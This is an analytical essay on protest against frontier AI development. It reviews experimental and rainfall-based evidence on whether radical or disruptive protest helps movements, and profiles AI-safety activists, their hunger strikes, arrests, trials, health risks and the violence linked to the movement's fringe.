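People who already dislike a cause may pay more attention to its worst protests, so it is hard to tell from a survey whether the protests caused the dislike. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to read about different protests. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six such experiments, with 3,399 participants by Psyciencia's count. The causes ranged from animal rights to opposition to abortion, and the tactics included blocking highways and vandalising property. Participants supported a movement less when its protests were more extreme, meaning harmful to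 others, highly disruptive or both. In five of the six experiments, this reaction also lowered their support for the movement's central aim.

Feinberg and colleagues' explanation is that people judged the extreme protests immoral, felt less connected to the movement and stopped identifying with it. They call this a dilemma because the same protests can also pressure institutions and publicize a movement.

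Most movements contain several groups, though, and a tactic that hurts one may help another. A radical flank effect occurs when a movement's radical wing raises or lowers support for its moderate wing. Moderates might look sensible next to the radicals, or the public might see them all as the same. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this on 2,772 people in two experiments, one about animal rights and the other about climate change.

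Each participant first read about a group whose aims and tactics the researchers varied separately. When its tactics were moderate, the group held marches and teach-ins. When they were radical, the animal rights group blocked offices and doused delivery trucks in blood, and the climate group damaged property and threw stones at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated that group.

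Average support for the moderates rose when the first group used radical tactics, from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment and from 69.31 to 73.15, on a different scale, in the climate one. Both gains are small, at about 0.14 of a standard deviation. In the animal rights experiment, support for the group that used radical tactics fell by 0.95 points, roughly four times what the moderates gained. Neither experiment found any harm to the wider cause. Simpson and colleagues point out that participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which makes them more likely to compare the moderates favorably with the radicals than they would be in real life.

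Other experiments had mixed results. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports that blocking public transport and damaging infrastructure reduced support for the activists and for policies such as a carbon tax, while a moderate group gained no support. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues found that a radical flank helped the moderates in a British dispute over university catering but only hurt the radicals in an American dispute over fracking. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which blockades and spray paint damaged the activists' image but not support for climate action. Joly found much the same for obstructive climate protests.

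Small samples may explain some of this. An experiment needs about 800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 standard deviations. The two experiments by Dasch and colleagues had 485 and 455 people across all their groups, so each had at best about a one in three chance of detecting an effect that size. If the true effect is as small as Simpson and colleagues found, studies this small will often miss it, and those that detect it will tend to overestimate it.

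None of these experiments tested a fast. Hunger strikers don't block or harm other people, so their tactics fall outside what Feinberg and colleagues meant by extreme. Their aims may be a bigger problem. In the animal rights experiment, support for the first group fell from 4.46 to 2.53 when it wanted to end all use of animals for food, a larger drop than tactics involving blood and blockades caused. Radical aims also barely increased support for the moderates. Hunger strikers who demand an end to frontier AI development may therefore lose public support without adding much to support for groups such as PauseAI. How much they lose depends on how outlandish the public finds stopping AI, which may seem less outlandish than giving up meat.

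### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

The best-known evidence for a radical flank effect outside the laboratory comes from Britain. In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues used nationally representative surveys of 1,415 people before and after that week in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024). Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%, according to Climate Emergency Fund's *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* (2026). The fund pays for climate protest, so it has an interest in such results.

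Ostarek and colleagues linked the rise to growing awareness of Just Stop Oil. But people across the country could hear about the protests, so there was no comparison group, and other news in the same fortnight could have contributed. Some respondents may also have said they backed Friends of the Earth to show that they cared about the climate but weren't like the Just Stop Oil protesters. Simpson worked on both this study and the experiments, so the two are not fully independent.

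The evidence that Just Stop Oil set back its own cause is weak as well. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (2026) concludes that the group did not turn the public or policymakers against Britain's net zero policies, though its effect on support for the climate movement is less clear.

This result may not carry over to AI safety, because half the respondents already supported Friends of the Earth before anyone blocked the road. People can only become more supportive of a moderate group they have heard of, and PauseAI is surely much less well known. A hunger strike might be the public's introduction to the whole movement, in which case people would have no moderate group to compare the strikers with.

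### Rain on the day of the march

Michael Dickens was the forum member who thought effective altruists were too quick to call hunger strikes useless. Five months before Reichstadter's fast, he had published a review of the evidence, *Do Protests Work* (2025). He put the chance that protests work, at least in some settings, at 90%. He had donated to PauseAI US in 2024 and said he would prefer to find that protests work.

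Dickens set aside studies that only compare places with and without protests, because protests happen where people already support the cause. He relied mainly on studies that use differences in rainfall. Bad weather keeps people at home, and whether it rains more than usual in a county on a given day has nothing to do with local politics. If counties that stayed dry on the day of a national protest later vote differently from counties that got wet, the protest is the likely reason. Researchers can check this by repeating the calculation with rain on other dates, which should not predict how counties vote.

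| Protest | Estimated effect | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Earth Day, 1970 | Fewer birth defects a decade later where it stayed dry, and more support for environmental spending, clearly so only among under-20s | Rain on other days predicted nothing |
| Tea Party, 2009 | Rain cut later Republican votes by about 1% of the population | Rain on almost no other date out of 627 had as large an effect |
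| Women's March, 2017 | Women candidates' vote share rose by about 2.5 points | Rain did not predict attendance, so the researchers used a mix of weather measures |
| Black Lives Matter, 2020 | Democratic vote share rose by 2.7 points | Six of nine other periods also gave a "significant" effect |
| Violent civil rights-era protests, 1960s | Democratic vote share among white voters fell by about 5.6 points | No weather test of the peaceful protests |

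Dickens dropped the Black Lives Matter result because of the failed check. He estimated from the Tea Party and Women's March results that when an extra 1% of the population protests, the side they favour gains about 12 points of vote share. When he assumed that two similar studies had found no effect and gone unpublished, the estimate fell to about 6 points and was no longer statistically significant.

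Two studies are weak evidence for any such number, and applying it to a hunger strike gives an absurd result. Two people fasting outside Anthropic are about 0.00024% of San Francisco's population, which would imply an effect of three thousandths of a percentage point. Any effect of a hunger strike has to come through news coverage or the people inside the building.

Dickens doubted that his findings apply to hunger strikes, and the limits he listed support his doubt. His review covered only large, nationwide protests in the United States, and he noted that such widespread protests can't have had aims far outside the mainstream.

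### What carries over to a few people outside a company

The prison studies' finding that third parties matter applies to AI companies too, but the prisoners' success rate doesn't carry over, and neither do the findings about crowds. The Irish wrongdoer feared his neighbours, and Scholz had voters to think about. Anthropic and DeepMind depend most on their staff, their investors and the governments that could regulate them. So despite Samin's doubts, Trazzi's interest in sympathetic employees makes more sense than an appeal to passers-by.

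The experiments on backlash apply directly to Stop AI's blockades but only loosely to fasting. A fast could still cause backlash, because people withdraw support when they can't see themselves in the protesters, and few people can imagine starving over a danger they have barely heard of. They might equally feel sorry for the striker, or curious. An experiment could test this cheaply by giving people the same argument about AI in an article about a fast, an article about an ordinary picket, or an article about no protest at all. About 2,400 readers, split evenly among the three versions, would be enough to detect effects as small as those Simpson and colleagues found. The experiment could also measure Samin's worry that a fast makes people wary of the messenger.

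Reporting bias affects strikers as well as researchers. Someone deciding whether to fast will probably think of Gandhi or the suffragettes, whose strikes are famous because they had some effect. Strikes that prisoners gave up on the third day were recorded only in medical files. Anyone who judges hunger strikes by the ones they have heard of is using a far more selective sample than Scanlan and colleagues did, and may conclude that the others failed only because they stopped too soon.

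## What protest work has meant for the people who chose it

Protest careers are hard to judge because the AI protesters whose histories are public are mostly those who made the news. Someone who organised a few pickets and went back to research left little public record. The few known cases can show what the work involved for particular people and what they lost by doing it, but not how often protest work turns out well or badly.

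### Four people who chose protest

Trazzi had left AI research for film-making before he began his strike, according to Morgan (2026). After his documentary, he founded Stop The AI Race, which organises marches on the companies' offices.

Elmore has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and worked on wild animal welfare at a think tank, according to Goldman. She has written that she did not work on AI safety until campaigning for a pause became possible.

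Reichstadter was an experienced protester before he turned to AI. In April 2022 he went on a two-week hunger strike over climate change outside the offices of the mayor of Miami-Dade County. Two months later he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. He told Morgan that he had worried about powerful AI since college and that ChatGPT made the fear concrete. He moved to San Francisco in 2024 after meeting Kirchner. Morgan writes that Reichstadter left Stop AI in August 2025 amid internal disputes, while the group says it removed him. If Morgan's date is right, Reichstadter had no organisation supporting him when he began his fast a few weeks later. The break wasn't complete, since he spoke at a Stop AI press conference the following year.

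Wynd Kaufmyn had retired after 40 years of teaching engineering at City College of San Francisco. She met Reichstadter and Kirchner at a pro-Palestinian protest, began going to Stop AI's meetings and later joined its leadership council. Morgan quotes her as saying the cause is "really about being anti-establishment".

Of these four, only Trazzi had worked in AI safety research. That is some evidence against the concern that protest draws talent away from research, although lesser-known protesters may have different backgrounds.

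### The work and who pays for it

Much of an organiser's work is ordinary office work. When Altman's home was attacked in April 2026, Elmore was travelling to Washington to prepare a demonstration and meet members of Congress. PauseAI vets its volunteers and controls its messaging closely. Other campaigners only lobby. Connor Leahy runs the American arm of ControlAI, a group that briefs lawmakers on the dangers of superintelligence. In Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, he said that most people he talks to in Congress had not heard about these issues.

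Before an OpenAI protest in early 2024, Elmore wrote a press release that confused the company's charter with its usage policy, which made OpenAI's conduct sound worse than it was. She corrected the error where she could find it and went ahead with the protest. Samin, who attended, then accused her of misleading people. Elmore described herself as a "one woman show" on media at the time and resolved to have her first employee check everything. A larger organisation would probably have caught the mistake.

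Some of these jobs are paid. In 2023 Elmore was raising money almost entirely for her own salary. PauseAI has since gained the Future of Life Institute's backing and a chief executive, Maxime Fournes. Stop AI has five co-leaders and a press coordinator, but their titles don't show whether they are paid. Trazzi relied on donors to make his film. Elmore has complained that influential effective altruists rejected her grant applications because they disliked protests. If she is right, an organiser may have to look beyond the funders who support most AI safety research.

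The marches those organisers held in 2026 were small. Stop The AI Race marched in San Francisco in March and again on 11 July, when it expected about 200 people from 13 groups. *Photos* (Hunter, 2026) reported "hundreds" walking from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (KQED, 2026) covered an October rally that was part of a nationwide protest. More than 100 people demonstrated at Anthropic on 19 November, the day its shares began trading. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reported that PauseAI drew about 1,000 people to a rally on 21 November and that hundreds joined a London march on 5 December, organised by the climate group Extinction Rebellion and a newer group, Pull The Plug.

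Many people at these protests came for reasons other than the risk of extinction. The blogger Scott Alexander estimated that about half the participants in Stop The AI Race's protests came from the AI safety world and half from groups such as opponents of data centres. Stop AI now talks about surveillance and job losses as well as extinction. An organiser who took up the work to warn about superintelligence therefore spends part of it on other people's grievances. This brings larger crowds but makes it harder to tell what they are asking for.

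### Arrests and trials

Stop AI began blocking OpenAI's premises in September 2024. The group announced that Kirchner and Reichstadter would stand trial the following January for blocking an entrance twice and a road once, though it expected a postponement.

Kaufmyn was the first member to stand trial in San Francisco. On 22 February 2025 she and other protesters chained and padlocked OpenAI's front door and sat down in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, police told them they could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused, so officers cited them and cut the chain.

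Kaufmyn wanted to use the necessity defence, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that her lawyer had subpoenaed Altman for evidence about the dangers of AI. A member of the defence team served the subpoena while Altman was on stage at a San Francisco theatre, and a court quashed it the next month. Stop AI had hoped the trial would put the threat of extinction before a jury.

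In June 2026 the jury convicted her of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with it, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. She faced up to a year in jail and had guessed she would get about 30 days. The judge sentenced her to 14 days, of which she had to serve seven, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. She also had to pay fines or do 128 hours of community service, and to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, an order her lawyer planned to challenge.

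The jail term was short, but it began almost 18 months after the blockade. It drew more attention than the trial. Only one news outlet came to Stop AI's press conference before the trial, whereas Democracy Now!, a national news programme, interviewed Kaufmyn in jail and said she was believed to be the first person jailed for protesting against AI development. A protester who notices this has a reason to seek a harsher punishment, much as a hunger striker has to fast for longer.

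Reichstadter has had more trouble with the law. In November 2025 he and two other activists went to court for trial, but the judge postponed it until 5 December. "I'm willing to do whatever it nonviolently takes," he told reporters (Levy, 2025). Shortly before the new date, police arrested him outside OpenAI for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay away, according to KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*. He spent time in jail before Kaufmyn did, though he was held after his arrest rather than serving a sentence. In February 2026 he was still awaiting trial over the protests of a year earlier. In November 2026, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, police arrested him and three others for blocking the company's front doors, according to *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026).

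Younger people have started taking the same risk, with far more of their working lives ahead of them than Kaufmyn had. In August 2026 about 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours, and the occupation ended in arrests (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*).

### What a long fast does to the body

A hunger strike carries little legal risk, but it can kill. The body uses up most of its stored sugar in about a day and then burns fat and muscle, including heart muscle. As it runs short of minerals such as potassium, the heart can lose its rhythm and stop, sometimes with little warning. Lack of thiamine (vitamin B1) can damage the brain within weeks and leave survivors with permanent memory loss. The ten Irish republican prisoners who starved themselves to death in 1981 lasted between 46 and 73 days. Callender has spoken of going 40 days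 or more. People who are thin or already ill can die much sooner, and no length of fast is safe for everyone.

Starvation can also cause confusion, which makes it risky to rely on a striker's own judgement about when to stop. Callender's health thresholds protect him only if he, or someone he trusts, can still tell when he has passed them.

The danger continues when the fast ends. Food makes the body release insulin, which moves phosphate, potassium and magnesium from the blood into the cells. In a starved person, blood levels of these minerals can fall low enough to cause heart failure or seizures. Doctors call this refeeding syndrome. It killed prisoners freed from camps at the end of the Second World War, and it can occur after as little as about five days with almost no food. Anyone ending a fast of several days needs a doctor's supervision before eating again.

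Reichstadter said he ended his hunger strike because his "body was beginning to shut down". He and Trazzi both went back to campaigning, but that is little evidence of how risky a strike would be for someone else.

### Finding other work afterwards

These careers can't show whether protesting makes it harder to get a job at an AI company or in government. Kaufmyn had retired, and the other three continued protesting instead of applying for those jobs.

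An arrest can cause problems, though. Applicants for an American security clearance must report recent arrests, including those that led to no conviction, and foreigners must state on the standard visa form whether they have ever been arrested. Reporting an arrest doesn't lead to automatic refusal in either case, but it does invite questions. Someone who joins a legal march has nothing of this kind to declare, but an employer could still find photographs of the march and hold them against an applicant, who might never learn the reason for the rejection.

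### Kirchner's disappearance and the attack on Altman's home

In autumn 2025 Stop AI chose a new leader, Matthew Hall, who wanted its message to rely less on fear of extinction. According to Morgan, Kirchner objected and walked out of a planning meeting in November. He later asked for access to the group's money, and when Hall refused, Kirchner allegedly hit him several times in the head. Hall says Kirchner told him that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Kirchner apologised, but the group expelled him. He then missed a court date and disappeared.

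Callers told police that he had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people", and the company told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place. Stop AI members told Morgan they knew of no specific threat. Friends said he had been under great stress and had feared that AI would harm his sister. He was still missing when Kaufmyn's trial began in 2026. At her press conference, she told him, "We're worried about you and we really care about you," and asked him to get in touch.

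On 10 April 2026 a 20-year-old man allegedly tried to firebomb Altman's home. He also went to OpenAI's headquarters, where he allegedly tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the violence and said he had never been a member.

But he had used both groups' public forums. PauseAI said he posted 34 messages on its chat server over two years, none of them an explicit call to violence. In one he wrote that it was "time to actually act". On Stop AI's forum he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and the group says he stopped posting after someone told him firmly that it would. The rule kept talk of violence off the forum, but it also ended his contact with people there.

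Goldman sets out two views of who bears responsibility. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher and longtime critic of these groups, argues that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious people even when nobody calls for violence. She accepts that Elmore never advocates violence, but says that when prominent figures keep insisting that extinction is imminent, "it should not be surprising when someone is driven to extreme ...".

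Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warns against confusing people who want AI regulated or paused with people who want to destroy technology by force. He thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of campaign groups. He also points out that the Luddites turned to violence after others ignored their concerns, so dismissing today's campaigners could make extremism more likely.

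Weiss-Blatt's mechanism is plausible, and the worries that Kirchner's friends describe are consistent with it, but two cases aren't enough to tell how strong it is. Someone may seek out a protest group because he is already frightened, and he could have found the same warning elsewhere, such as in the 2023 statement about the risk of extinction, which Altman himself signed. Lubrano's distinction is also sound, but it concerns what the groups want, while Weiss-Blatt worries about what some listeners do with the message.

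People who sincerely believe that AI may kill everyone can't be expected to keep quiet about it, but they can avoid claiming more certainty than they have, particularly about dates. After Kirchner vanished, Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, urged activists to stop saying that AGI might kill everyone by 2027. Activists can also give frightened people something useful to do. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that this was why non-violent organising mattered more after the attack.

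### Working inside or outside

The case for working inside companies and government rests on expertise. AI policy depends on technical questions, such as how to tell whether a rival is secretly training a model, and officials who can't judge the answers have to trust someone else's judgment. People listen to Leahy partly because he rebuilt an early OpenAI model as a student in 2019. Insiders can also resign, which picketers can't. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, drew worldwide attention when he left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and the chief executives' agreement on pacing in September 2026 followed a resignation at Anthropic.

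Elmore replies that AI safety has used only half of the available tactics. She borrows a distinction from animal advocacy between an "inside game", which means working within the institutions one wants to change, and an "outside game", which means putting pressure on them. She argues that meat producers are more willing to accept a moderate group's reforms when the alternative is a protest campaign. She thinks advocates don't need to draft laws, because their job is to show politicians what the public wants. She also fears that people who depend on AI companies for pay or access will adopt the companies' views, and that the public is baffled by people who warn about a technology while helping to build it.

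Elmore's comparison with animal advocacy depends on protests putting pressure on companies. Polls in 2023 found that most Americans supported a pause, but agreeing with a pollster takes little effort, and most marches in 2026 drew hundreds of people. This could mean that many supporters are waiting for someone to mobilise them, or that few care enough to turn up. Elmore concedes that public campaigning could turn AI into a partisan issue, though she expects that to happen anyway.

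Pho describes a gap between the urgency AI safety advocates express and their openness to drastic measures. Samin's objections to the hunger strikes show that this gap needn't be hypocrisy.

The two approaches also need different people. A researcher who is close to a useful result, or who has an official's trust, gives up a lot by leaving to organise marches. Elmore gave up no AI research, and her willingness to argue in public would have been less useful in a laboratory. It also matters how easily someone else could do the work. If a company can fill a safety job with an equally good applicant, the field loses little when one person turns it down, but a city without an organiser may have no protests. This argument is weaker if the company would hire someone who cares less about safety.

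Few people have to commit to protest work all at once. Someone with a research job could have joined the July march, which was on a Saturday, or helped a local group in the evenings for a few months, before deciding whether to do such work full time. Chaining a door or refusing food for weeks is much harder to undo, and people can find out whether they are good at organising without doing either.
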